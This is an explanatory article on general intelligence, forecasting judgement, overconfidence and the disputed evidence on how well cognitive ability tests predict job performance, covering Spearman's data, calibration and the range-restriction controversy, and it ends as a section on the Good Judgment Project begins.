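# General cognitive ability, judgement, success and overconfidence in people, organisations and AI systems

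## What do intelligence, judgement, success and overconfidence mean here?

General cognitive ability, also called general intelligence or *g*, is what different mental tests measure in common. Psychologists infer it because, for more than a century, they have observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even very different ones. Other researchers study how accurate people's beliefs are and how well people know the limits of their own knowledge. Both lines of research bear on whether the people who score highest on tests also succeed in life, judge uncertain matters well and recognise when a problem is beyond them. Researchers now ask similar questions about organisations and AI systems. In everyday speech the word "smart" covers nearly all of these qualities, so the terms first need separate definitions.

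### General ability

The British psychologist Charles Spearman made the founding argument for general intelligence in 1904. At a preparatory school that mainly trained boys for Harrow, he collected examination results in four subjects and a ranking of musical ability. He also tested whether each boy could hear two tones and write down which was higher. He then calculated the correlation between every pair of measures. Correlations run from −1 to 1. A correlation of 1 means that two measures rank the boys in the same order, 0 means that a boy's position on one doesn't help predict his position on the other, and a negative correlation means that boys who are high on one tend to be low on the other.

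| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | 0.83 | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | | 0.40 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | |

Every figure is positive. People who were good at French were, unsurprisingly, also good at classics, but they were also better at telling two notes apart.

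Spearman also noticed that the figures shrink from left to right along almost any row. A single shared factor would produce this order. If that factor is all that links two tests, the correlation between them equals the product of their correlations with the factor, so a test that correlates more strongly with the factor also correlates more strongly with the other tests. The classics figure is 1.24 times the English one for French, 1.09 times for maths, 1.22 times for pitch and 1.24 times for music. If one factor explained all the correlations, these ratios would be the same. Spearman concluded that different mental activities correlate because they all draw on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)".

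He claimed more than his data supported. His pitch figures came only from the 22 boys who took music lessons. After he corrected for measurement error, the correlation between general intelligence and general sensory discrimination was 1.04 in this school and 1.01 in a village school, although a true correlation cannot exceed 1. He averaged these with lower values from a second formula, got 1.00, and concluded that general intelligence and general sensory discrimination were the same.

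The positive correlations themselves have held up much better. They appear across many kinds of task and many populations, as van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues note in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006). According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, the general factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in intelligence test scores, and narrower abilities and chance account for the rest.

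Fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying on stored knowledge, is one of the broad abilities just below the general factor. *Lost Dynamics and the Dynamics of Loss*, a study of cognitive decline, measured it with tasks in which people completed sequences of abstract designs and spotted similarities among them, working out the rule for each item themselves. The study measured accumulated knowledge, which psychologists call crystallized intelligence, with a multiple-choice vocabulary test, where reasoning is little help with an unfamiliar word.

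Fluid intelligence and knowledge change differently with age. Raymond Cattell, who drew the distinction, held that fluid intelligence rises until young adulthood, levels off and then declines, while knowledge can keep growing well into adulthood and falls only slowly towards the end of life (as recounted in *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition*). Much real work needs both. Domain expertise is a kind of knowledge in this sense. It is skill at familiar kinds of task within one field, and it comes from long practice. A veteran surgeon may do worse on abstract pattern problems than she did at twenty-five and still be a far better surgeon.

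### One factor, several possible causes

A factor shared across tests does not show that there is a single underlying ability that some people have more of. Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, used dice throws to imitate test scores and reproduced Spearman's pattern from overlapping ingredients, none of which was common to all the scores. He argued that Spearman's cases were equally consistent with the presence or absence of a general ability.

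Thomson's idea grew into sampling theory. Suppose the mind contains 1,000 independent processes of equal weight, and each test draws on a random batch of them. A test that uses 40% of the processes and a test that uses 80% will have about 320 in common, and that overlap alone makes the scores correlate at about 0.57. In general, the expected correlation is √p × √q, where p and q are the shares of processes that the two tests use. Sampling theory is hard to refute because a single common factor would also produce correlations of this form, a product of one number per test. *Measuring mental capacity*, a comparison of modern versions of the two models, finds them statistically indistinguishable, though they imply radically different accounts of how the brain works.

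Van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, mutualism, and took the mathematics from ecology. A lake that is good in one respect may be good in most, because its plants, animals and water affect one another, and nobody needs a "lake factor" to explain it. In their model every mental process grows towards a ceiling of its own, and the processes help one another along. Better short-term memory helps a child to develop better strategies, and better strategies make the memory more efficient. Once growth stops, the level of each process is

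x_i = K_i + Σ M_ij x_j

where K_i is the ceiling the process would reach alone and M_ij is the help it gets from process j. Take just two processes, with ceilings that vary equally and are wholly unrelated across people, and let each add 0.2 of its own level to the other. The adult levels then correlate at 2(0.2)/(1 + 0.2²), or about 0.38. No general ability went in. With equal help among all the processes, the model implies exactly the same pattern of covariation as a one-factor model, as van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) point out in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*.

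None of these explanations is generally accepted. After a century of research, researchers still disagree about what *g* would be, whether speed of processing, working memory, brain size or something else. Critics of sampling theory object that brain damage sometimes destroys one narrow ability and spares the rest. Gignac argues against mutualism that the general factor is already stable from about the age of three, before abilities have had much time to strengthen one another, but the model's defenders dispute the premise. Van der Maas and colleagues accept that all three mechanisms may be at work.

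They also compare general ability to temperature and to an economic index. Temperature makes several thermometers agree because it drives all their readings, whereas an economic index summarises how companies are doing without making them prosper. General ability could be like either. An index can still be an excellent predictor, so the evidence on what test scores predict holds under both accounts. But the common factor doesn't guarantee that high scorers will excel at a task quite unlike the tests. The same caution applies to the general factor that researchers extract from AI benchmark scores.

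### Judgement and success

Judgement means reaching accurate beliefs and sound choices under uncertainty. Unlike a question on an intelligence test, a question about next year's politics has no known answer when people respond to it. Mellers, Stone and colleagues, in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), studied a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency launched to track the accuracy of such predictions. One question was whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011. A clever newcomer might read that most members were in favour and conclude that recognition was close, but someone who knew the institution would know that the permanent members of the Security Council have many ways to delay a vote.

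Judgement differs from intelligence partly because of knowledge and thinking style. Mellers and colleagues define thinking style as how people typically think, as opposed to how well they can think. A person may be able to find the flaw in a favourite theory but never look for it. In this tournament, individual differences in forecasting accuracy were surprisingly consistent over time. That is evidence against some sceptics' suspicion that accurate political forecasts are just chance matches between events and what the forecaster already believed, since lucky forecasters should not stay ahead on new questions.

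Success, which covers pay, rank, a supervisor's rating and the survival of a company, is even further removed from test performance. When writing about how to choose people for posts, Spearman wanted to weigh general intelligence against instruction, force of will, physical constitution, honesty and zeal. Opportunity and luck matter too. If 100 managers each take a gamble with a 20% chance of paying off, and another 100 take one with an 80% chance for the same stakes, on average 20 of the first group will look brilliant and 20 of the second will look like failures.

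Companies that promote on results alone will therefore promote some people with bad judgement. In *The End of Overconfidence*, a review of a book by the psychologist Don Moore, Krueger and Heck report his argument that firms should reward well-calculated risks even when they go wrong. But they think he overlooks the difference between knowing the odds and deciding how much risk to take. The manager with the 20% gamble, for example, may have known the odds and accepted the risk.

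Confidence and success also often go together. Moore argues that ability produces both, though the pattern is easily read as confidence bringing success. Krueger and Heck describe an experiment in which Moore and two colleagues raised people's expectations of doing well on a test. The optimists did no better than the pessimists, although outsiders asked to predict the result had expected them to do better.

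### Three kinds of overconfidence

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, found researchers using one word for different errors, and separated them.

- **Overestimation** is thinking one performed better than one did. A student believes he got five questions right out of ten and got three.
- **Overplacement** is thinking one ranks higher among others than one does. A student guesses that she came top of the class, and half the class beat her.
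- **Overprecision** is being surer that one's beliefs are accurate than the evidence warrants. Researchers ask for the length of the Nile, say, along with a range that the person is 90% sure contains the answer. Over many such questions the truth should fall inside the range nine times in ten. It falls inside less than half the time.

A person can make one of these errors without the others, or while erring in the opposite direction on another. Three invented students, each taking a ten-question quiz in a different class, show how:

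| | Own score | Own guess | Class average | Guess at class average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Ben | 9 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Carla | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 |

Ana overestimates her score but places herself below her classmates, when she is level with them. Ben underestimates his score but thinks he beat the others. Ana's quiz was hard and Ben's was easy, and errors about score and errors about rank tend to move in opposite directions as difficulty changes. Carla underestimates her score but has her rank right. Suppose she is 90% sure that she scored between 5 and 7, but her true score is higher, and her ranges miss in this way on quiz after quiz. Then she is overprecise, because she is too sure that she did badly.

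One popular method of measuring overconfidence cannot distinguish overestimation from overprecision. The researcher asks a question, for example whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and then asks how sure the person is of their answer, from 50% to 100%. Anyone who is too sure has overrated both their performance and the precision of their knowledge. By Moore and Healy's count, about 64% of empirical studies of overconfidence examined overestimation, and roughly three-quarters of those used this method. A finding that some group is "overconfident" therefore means little unless the reader knows what the researchers asked.

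### Scoring a probability

The standard measure of accuracy in forecasting is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probabilities and what happened. Lower is better. Mellers and colleagues give the case of a question with two possible outcomes, where a forecaster puts 75% on one of them and it happens. That outcome counts as 1 and the other as 0:

(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125

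If the other outcome had happened, the score would have been 1.125. The scale runs from 0, for certainty in the right answer, to 2, for certainty in the wrong one. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.5. Some researchers count only one of the two terms, which halves every score, so anyone comparing scores from different studies needs to check which version each study used.

Squaring the gaps gives forecasters the best expected score when they report the probability they believe. A forecaster who correctly believes an event has a 75% chance can expect a score of 0.375 by reporting 75%. Exaggerating to 100% or hedging at 50% would each give a worse expected score of 0.5.

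Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the statements turn out true. To check it, one sorts a person's statements by the confidence attached to them and counts. Here is an invented forecaster:

| Stated confidence | Statements | Came true | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| 75% | 40 | 26 | 65% |
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 75% |

She is well calibrated at 60% confidence but overconfident at 90%, where she feels surest but is right only three times in four. Establishing this takes many statements, because with 50 at each confidence level, chance alone will often shift the share she gets right by seven percentage points.

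A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without knowing much. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts don't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. His average Brier score is 0.42, where lower is better. Another forecaster, who says 90% before every wet day and 10% before every dry one, scores 0.02, even though her calibration is worse because she is less confident than her record justifies.

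### Reading a correlation

Much of the evidence on ability consists of correlations. When a test is meant to predict later performance, psychologists call the correlation between test scores and that performance the test's validity. A correlation such as 0.31 is hard to picture, so it helps to convert it into the chance that, of two people drawn at random, the one with the higher test score also performs better.

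If test scores and performance together follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the probability that the higher scorer of two people also performs better is 0.5 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation. A plot of the difference in test score against the difference in performance, for many pairs of people, shows why. The higher scorer performs better when both differences have the same sign, which is true in two opposite quarters of the plot. With no correlation, the points form a round cloud, and half of them lie in those quarters. A positive correlation squeezes the cloud towards the diagonal that runs through them. Stretching the plot until the cloud is round again widens each of those quarters from a right angle by arcsin(r). Together they then take up 0.5 + arcsin(r)/π of the full circle, and so contain that share of the pairs.

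| Correlation | Variation shared (r²) | Higher scorer also performs better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.22 | 5% | 57% |
| 0.31 | 10% | 60% |
| 0.51 | 26% | 67% |
| 0.83 | 69% | 81% |

The last row is the correlation between classics and French at Spearman's school. Even at that correlation, the pupil who was better at classics would be worse at French in about one pair in five. At 0.31, the candidate who scores higher on the test is the better performer six times in ten, compared with five for a coin toss. That is a slight advantage when choosing between two candidates, but an employer who hires thousands of people would notice it in the average. Spearman noted that the best musician in his school was far from the top intellectually, and remarked that a correlation measures a tendency and leaves room for such cases.

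A correlation also depends on the group in which it is measured. Among people a firm has already selected for their high scores, the same test will appear to predict less well, an effect psychologists call range restriction.

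## How well does general ability predict success?

General cognitive ability predicts how well people do their jobs, though less well than psychologists believed for decades. In a 1998 summary of research on hiring, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter estimated the correlation between ability test scores and job performance at 0.51. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lowered the estimate to 0.31, partly using the same data. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (Sackett, Demeke and colleagues, 2023) used only studies from this century and found 0.22. The higher scorer of two people is the better performer about 67% of the time if the correlation is 0.51, 60% if it is 0.31 and 57% if it is 0.22.

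The average correlation researchers observed was only 0.28. Two statistical corrections raised it to 0.51, and most of the argument since 2022 has been about one of them.

### From 0.28 to 0.51

The data came from the United States Employment Service, which ran more than 700 studies of its General Aptitude Test Battery over several decades. In most of them, researchers tested current employees and compared their scores with their supervisors' ratings. In the others, they tested applicants but did not show employers the scores. Hunter analysed the earlier studies in 1983, and he and Schmidt later took their figure from his results for jobs of medium complexity.

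Hunter's first correction was for disagreement between supervisors. When two supervisors rate the same employee, their ratings correlate at only about 0.52 to 0.60, so part of any rating reflects the rater and not the employee. No test of the employee could predict that part, which lowers the correlation between test scores and ratings. To remove this effect, researchers divide the raw correlation by the square root of the correlation between raters. Hunter used 0.60, and 0.28/√0.60 is 0.36. The result estimates how well the test predicts performance itself, provided that what supervisors agree on is performance.

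The second correction is for range restriction. People whom a firm has hired for their high scores are fairly alike in those scores, so differences in score account for less of the difference in their performance. But an employer who is choosing among applicants wants to know the correlation among applicants. The standard formula is

corrected r = ru / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

where r is the correlation among the people hired and u is the applicants' standard deviation (a measure of how widely their scores spread) divided by that of the people hired.

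The formula assumes that hiring on the test narrows the spread of scores but doesn't change the average gain in performance that goes with each extra point, or how much performance varies among people with the same score. Set the variance of performance among the people hired at 1. The test accounts for r² of it and everything else for 1 − r². Scores spread u times as widely among applicants, so the variance the test accounts for grows to r²u² while the rest stays at 1 − r². The correlation among applicants is the square root of the test's share of the new total, or ru / √(r²u² + 1 − r²), which rearranges to the formula above.

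A raw correlation of 0.25 becomes 0.36 if u is 1.5, but only 0.27 if u is 1.1. This is why psychologists have argued so much over u, which most studies of hiring don't report. Hunter used a u of 1.5, which raised his estimate from 0.36 to 0.51.

### Were the employees really so alike?

Hunter had no applicants' scores, so he pooled the employees from all the jobs in his data and used the spread of their scores as the spread for each job's applicants. This makes u too large, because people who apply for the same job, such as accountant, are more alike than the workforce as a whole. Sackett and Ostgaard found in 1994 that the scores of applicants for a given job varied about 10% less than those of the workforce.

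That alone would not have sunk the estimate. Sackett and colleagues had a more basic objection, which was that the employers in these studies had not used the test to hire anyone. They had hired in some other way, for example by interview, and an interview narrows the spread of test scores only so far as it picks the people the test would have picked. If the hiring method correlates with the test at c, and hiring shrinks the spread of scores on the method itself to a fraction s of what it was, then the spread of test scores shrinks to

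√(1 − c²(1 − s²))

If a firm hires the top half of its applicants on the test itself, the spread of test scores shrinks to 0.60 of its original value, and u is 1.67. If it hires the top half on an interview that correlates with the test at 0.5, the spread shrinks only to 0.92, and u is 1.09. Sackett and colleagues found no other common hiring method that correlated with ability tests at much more than 0.5. With a method that correlated at 0.8, employers would have had to reject about nineteen in twenty applicants to reduce the spread to Hunter's figure of 0.67, and Sackett and colleagues did not believe that employers across the United States had hired that way.

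Other researchers had overcorrected in a different way. When they pooled results from many studies (a meta-analysis), they typically took a value for u from the few studies that had applicants' scores and applied it to the rest. For example, Salgado and colleagues gathered 120 European studies of ability tests and had values of u for 20 of them. They applied the average, 1.61, to all 120, although 78% of the studies had tested current employees. Together with the correction for noisy ratings, this raised the correlation from a raw 0.29 to 0.62.

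The researchers had inferred more than half of those 20 values from the share of applicants a firm hired, assuming that the firm hired on test scores alone. Sackett and two colleagues checked that assumption against admissions to 174 American colleges, where they had test scores for both applicants and students. On average, the colleges made offers to 62% of applicants. If they had gone by test scores alone, u would have been 1.54. It was 1.2, because colleges also consider other things.

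Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) recalled in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* that a journal reviewer had asked why they hadn't published the work forty years earlier and saved the field a lot of trouble. The researchers had made the same error in their own research and taught it to their students.

To fix this, they dropped the correction for range restriction wherever nobody had a sound estimate of how much the range was restricted, but kept the correction for noisy ratings. The new figure is based on four sets of studies.

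| Studies | Raw correlation | Corrected for noisy ratings |
|---|---|---|
| US Employment Service, earlier | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| US Employment Service, later | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Europe | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| United Kingdom | 0.22 | 0.28 |

These average 0.31, weighted by the number of people in each. Dropping the range correction takes Hunter's own figure from 0.51 back to 0.36, which explains about three-quarters of the fall to 0.31. The rest comes from the additional studies and from including simple and complex jobs as well as those of medium complexity.

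Sackett and colleagues accept that 0.31 is too low if there was any range restriction at all, but they prefer a small underestimate to a large overestimate. They think the most restriction an average study could plausibly have would come from hiring only one applicant in twenty, using a method that correlates with the test at 0.5. Correcting for that would raise the estimate from 0.31 to about 0.35.

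### The critics

Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, argued that current employees can be much more alike than applicants were, and described settings in which this would happen. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023) replied in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* that such settings exist but are uncommon, and that anyone who knows how much restriction there was should correct for it. The two sides agree on the formulas but disagree about what employers were doing in several hundred old studies, most of which did not record it.

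If hiring on a test narrows the range of scores, the raw correlation should be lower in firms that do it, and there is some indirect evidence that it is. Critics cited a 1984 meta-analysis by Schmitt and colleagues to argue that it makes no difference whether researchers test employees or applicants. In *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues pointed out that, later in the quoted sentence, Schmitt and colleagues say the opposite about firms that hired on the test. The raw correlation was 0.34 among current employees, 0.30 among applicants when the firm ignored the scores, and 0.26 when it used them. The lower correlation in firms that used the scores fits Sackett's argument, though the studies also differed in other ways.

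Ones and Viswesvaran (2023) raised a harder objection in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*. They complained that Sackett and colleagues had inferred how alike the employees were, when the test manual gave the spread of scores for every sample. Employees can vary less than applicants whether or not the employer used a test, perhaps because weak employees were dismissed, the best were promoted out of the job, or the strongest candidates turned the offer down. A formula about hiring methods doesn't account for any of these causes.

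This was a fair complaint about the 2022 paper, and Sackett and colleagues answered it with data. They had the raw scores from the later Employment Service studies, which covered about 38,000 people, as many as the earlier ones. They applied Hunter's method to these scores, adjusted for the 10% difference between the workforce and applicants, and got a u of 1.06. They had also found a 2019 paper in which Salgado and Moscoso went back to hundreds of the original technical reports behind Hunter's figure. Hunter had reported that employees' scores varied 0.67 times as much as the workforce's. Salgado and Moscoso got 0.77, which becomes 0.86 after the same adjustment.

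The formula shows what each of these does to Hunter's 0.36 for jobs of medium complexity.

| Basis for the correction | Employees' spread ÷ applicants' | u | Corrected validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| Later Employment Service studies | 0.94 | 1.06 | 0.38 |
| Earlier studies, Salgado and Moscoso's figure adjusted by 10% | 0.86 | 1.16 | 0.41 |
| Earlier studies, Hunter's figure adjusted by 10% | 0.74 | 1.34 | 0.46 |
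| Earlier studies, Hunter's own figure | 0.67 | 1.49 | 0.50 |

The last row falls just short of the published 0.51 because the inputs are rounded. Ones and Viswesvaran would accept the row above it as better than no correction. But Salgado and Moscoso found less restriction in the same studies Hunter used, and the later studies, which followed the same procedure, show hardly any restriction. So the evidence favours a figure near 0.4 for middling jobs in the twentieth century. For jobs in general, the same adjustment would raise the earlier Employment Service figure from 0.32 to 0.37 and the later one from 0.27 to 0.28. Sackett's 0.31 is probably a little low, but it is much closer than 0.51.

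Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, argued that the employees in any one occupation have been selected for ability even if they never took an ability test. Employers look for people who can plan, reason and learn, and they use educational qualifications that partly reflect ability. People also drift towards jobs that suit their abilities.

All of this is true, but how much it matters depends on the question. An employer wants to know how well the test separates applicants, and much of the sorting that Kulikowski describes has already happened by the time people apply. Someone interested in how much ability matters to performance in general might ask what would happen if people were assigned to jobs at random. The correct u for that question is larger, and so is the resulting correlation. Employers can't observe that correlation, because people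 don't apply for jobs at random.

Schoen, in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, welcomed the lower estimates but called it a dubious practice to use corrected validities in hiring at all. He has a point about what employers should expect. A firm that compares its staff's test scores with their managers' ratings will probably find a correlation nearer 0.2 than 0.3. Practitioners told Sackett's team they were relieved to hear this, because for years they had been unable to match the published figures and had wondered what they were doing wrong.

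### Ability matters more in complex jobs

An average over all jobs hides large differences between them. Ones and Viswesvaran reproduce the Employment Service results, grouped by job complexity. The table lists the raw correlations, the correlations corrected only for noisy ratings (using Hunter's value of 0.60), and the fully corrected values they recommend.

| Jobs | Studies | Raw | Noisy ratings only | Recommended by Ones and Viswesvaran |
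|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and managerial | 36 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| Complex setting-up work | 17 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| Technical and skilled | 151 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Semi-skilled | 201 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Unskilled | 20 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |

For skilled technicians, the estimated validity of an ability test is 0.34 or 0.66, depending on the source. With a correlation of 0.66, the higher scorer would be the better performer in nearly three out of four pairs of technicians.

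The recommended figures are even higher than Schmidt and Hunter's because they use a newer correction, which Hunter and Schmidt published with Le in 2006. Its logic is sound. An employer who hires by interview selects on applicants' real ability, which test scores measure with some error. That error is as large among the people hired as among the applicants, so the spread of scores narrows less than the spread of real ability. If a test has a reliability of 0.80 and the spread of scores among the people hired is 0.67 of the spread among applicants, the spread of real ability has fallen to about 0.56 of its original size. But the method starts from the same disputed 0.67 and magnifies the narrowing it implies. With the 0.94 from later studies, the spread of real ability falls only to 0.92, which leaves very little to correct.

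The pattern in the table doesn't depend on any of this, because the raw correlations more than double between unskilled and professional work. The lowest figure is based on only 20 studies, but the true difference is even larger if professionals are a more selected group than labourers. The usual explanation, which Kulikowski repeats, is that people with higher ability learn more about their job and learn it faster, and there is more to learn in complicated jobs.

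He also objects that setting Schmidt and Hunter's 0.51 against Sackett's 0.31 is "comparing apples and oranges", because the first is for jobs of medium complexity and the second is for all jobs. Sackett and colleagues included all jobs because they wanted to compare ability tests with interviews and other hiring methods, whose figures aren't limited to jobs of medium complexity. That makes sense for ranking hiring methods, but the row for professionals is more useful to a hospital or law firm that wants to know what ability tests can do for it.

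### Why the figure is lower for this century

Schmidt and Hunter's data on ability are all at least fifty years old, so Sackett, Demeke and colleagues gathered 153 samples from this century, covering 40,740 people. The raw correlation between ability and job performance averaged 0.16. Correcting for noisy ratings, and for range restriction in the studies of applicants, raised it to 0.22. The corrected correlation varied across settings with a standard deviation of 0.11, so it would lie between 0.08 and 0.36 in about eight settings out of ten.

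Sackett and colleagues offered a possible reason why ability predicts performance less well in newer data. The older data came mostly from manufacturing, where performance meant the quantity and quality of what a worker produced. Employers now care more about teamwork and helpfulness, which depend less on ability, so ability accounts for less of overall performance. Ones and Viswesvaran expected ability to matter more now, because work has become more complex and demands more knowledge and speed, and ability counted for more in complex work in the older data. They also noted that Schmidt and Hunter's figure of 0.51 was for medium-complexity jobs, so it excluded the simpler factory jobs. Neither side had tested its explanation.

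Ones and Viswesvaran also suspected that the studies were a biased sample. By 2000 almost everyone in the field accepted that ability tests work, so those still publishing on the subject may have been mainly people with a surprising result, or people promoting a new test who wanted to show that it beat the old one. Sackett and colleagues checked for this bias by comparing studies in which a new test had improved on ability tests, studies in which it had not, and studies that did not examine the question. The validity of ability tests did not differ among the three groups. It also did not differ significantly between the searchable literature and studies that consultants sent in from their own files. Sackett and colleagues called these checks preliminary.

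Range restriction could explain part of the decline, though it seems unlikely to explain all of it. Employers might now select so hard on degrees and earlier jobs that their staff are more alike than staff used to be. But by the formula, raising the modern studies' figure back to 0.31 would take a u of about 1.5, as much restriction as Hunter claimed for the old studies.

### What supervisors' ratings miss

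All these figures concern ratings by supervisors, who may rate a pleasant, reliable colleague above the one who is best at the work. Cucina and Hayes, two critics whose commentary Sackett and colleagues discuss, noted that ability predicts how well people aim and fire a handgun better than it predicts their supervisors' ratings of them. Intelligence is unlikely to matter more to shooting than to a whole job, so the likelier explanation is that shooting scores measure performance better than supervisors' ratings do.

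Another reason is that people try harder in some assessments than in others. In the 1980s the US Army had soldiers carry out set tasks, such as repairing a broken radio, while a trained observer ticked off each step. Most people try hard for an hour when someone is watching, so these tests measure what they can do. A supervisor's rating covers months of ordinary work, when an able person may not try as hard. Sackett and colleagues therefore expect ability to predict people's best performance more strongly than their typical performance.

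Ability also predicts how well people learn in higher education, in training and on the job. Sackett's team still consider it the best available predictor for jobs that need long and expensive training. But nobody had yet checked whether the error that inflated the job performance figures also affected the training figures. Military trainees had been selected partly on their test scores, so correcting for a restricted range of scores may have been justified in their case.

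Ability tests now look ordinary beside other hiring methods. In the revised estimates, structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same prepared questions, have a validity of 0.42, and tests of job knowledge 0.40. With the modern figure, ability tests drop from fifth place to twelfth. Sackett and colleagues also calculated that leaving the ability test out of a set of six hiring methods lowers validity from 0.66 to 0.46 on the old estimates, but only from 0.61 to 0.56 on the new ones. *Insights From an Updated Personnel Selection Meta-Analytic Matrix* (2024) extends the analysis and concludes that dropping the test generally lowers validity little or not at all, while substantially reducing the disadvantage to Black applicants.

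Ability itself matters more than this suggests. People have to learn a job before they can do well on a test of job knowledge, and as Ones and Viswesvaran point out, ability is one of the main reasons why some people learn it better. A knowledge score therefore already gives an employer much of the benefit of an ability score. The interview figure is also less certain than it looks. It is based on 7,864 people, against 88,894 for ability tests by Kulikowski's count, and the validity of a structured interview ranges from about 0.18 to 0.66 across settings, with much depending on who writes the questions.

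### Education, income and eminence

Ratings at work compare people who do the same job, so they miss one of the main ways ability could lead to success, by getting people into better jobs. Schmidt and Hunter (2004), in *General mental ability in the world of work*, argued that ability predicts both the level of occupation people reach and how well they perform once there, better than any other trait and better than experience. The dispute over range restriction undermines the claim about performance but hardly affects the one about occupational level, because researchers who follow a whole generation from school into middle age don't have to guess the range of ability in the unselected group.

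In *Intelligence and Socioeconomic Success* (2007), the sociologist Tarmo Strenze pooled studies in which researchers had measured ability first and success years later. Ability was most closely related to how much education people got, less closely to the status of their occupation, and only weakly to their income. This order makes sense because schools set work that resembles the tests, whereas pay also depends on what people want to do, where they live and how their industry is faring. For example, a brilliant student who becomes a priest will lower the correlation with income but not the one with education. Strenze also found that parents' social position and school grades predicted success almost as well as ability did.

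The main evidence about people at the very top of the range comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in the United States in the early 1970s. Its founders gave children of about 12 or 13 a college admissions test meant for people several years older. This test could distinguish among children in the top 1%, who all get nearly everything right on ordinary school tests. Decades later, the highest scorers within that top 1% were more likely than the rest to have earned doctorates, published research and registered patents. These are achievements in fields that reward abstract reasoning, and most of the group did not become eminent in anything.

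Sweden tested nearly all its young men for military service, and researchers can link the scores to what the men did later. *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer) used these records and found that chief executives, especially those of large companies, were well above average in cognitive ability but not exceptional. Many men with equal or higher scores never ran a company. *The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability among Top Earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023), which also used data on Swedish conscripts, found that average ability rose with pay over most of the range and then levelled off among high earners. The best paid scored slightly lower than the men just below them.

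Any modest correlation would produce part of this pattern. Suppose that ability and pay both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.3. People in the top 1% for pay are on average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean in pay, but only 0.3 × 2.67, or 0.8, above it in ability. That places the typical top earner at about the 79th percentile for ability, so roughly a fifth of the population is cleverer. But with a constant correlation, average ability would keep rising with pay. The observed plateau suggests that the differences between large and enormous salaries have little to do with ability, and more to do with luck, connections, ambition or choice of industry.

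### Can a person be too able?

The Swedish plateau doesn't show that extra ability stops helping beyond some point. Keuschnigg and colleagues looked at how able people are at each level of pay, but testing whether ability keeps helping requires looking at how much people earn at each level of ability. Suppose only the ablest third of the population can enter the professions, with the brightest the most likely to get in, and a few professionals then win huge salaries by lottery. The winners will be no cleverer on average than other professionals, so ability levels off at the top of the pay scale. Yet within that third, every extra point of ability still improves a person's chance of entering a profession, and therefore of winning a huge salary.

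In *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (2021), Brown, Wai and Chabris used long-running American and British studies that had measured ability in youth and followed people into adult life. They tested whether the relationship between ability and later education, work, health and social life changed at different levels of ability. For most outcomes, more ability went with better results, and they found no good evidence of a threshold above which it stopped helping or did harm. Averages over so many people can still hide particular jobs in which more ability doesn't help or does harm.

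Higher intelligence may help leaders only up to a point. Antonakis, House and Simonton, in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (2017), gave middle managers an intelligence test and had people who worked with them rate how they led. The ratings rose with intelligence up to a point well above average, then fell. Simonton had predicted this decades earlier. He thought a leader who is far cleverer than the group may propose solutions and use language that the others can't follow.

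The two findings are compatible, because colleagues were judging how the managers came across. A manager whose staff find her hard to follow may still make better decisions than one they admire, and the ratings would not show it. But her staff have to carry out those decisions, and they may do it badly if they don't understand her. To find out whether very able leaders do worse, researchers would have to compare the results of different leaders' groups, with leaders assigned by something other than their reputation.

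## Are more intelligent people better forecasters?

On average, more intelligent people make better forecasts, but the advantage is modest. In forecasting tournaments, the correlation between intelligence and accuracy is usually between 0.2 and 0.3, about the same as the correlation between intelligence and supervisors' ratings at work. Tournaments are the best direct test of judgement because they score forecasts against what happens rather than relying on a supervisor's opinion. A forecaster who gives a 90% chance to something that doesn't happen gets a bad Brier score, even if she argued for it well.

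### The Good Judgment Project

In the American intelligence agency's tournament, which began in 2011, five university-based groups competed to make the most accurate forecasts. The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and others at the University of Pennsylvania, beat the other four two years in a row. Mellers and colleagues then studied 743 of its forecasters, who had all taken part in both years and made at least 30 predictions.

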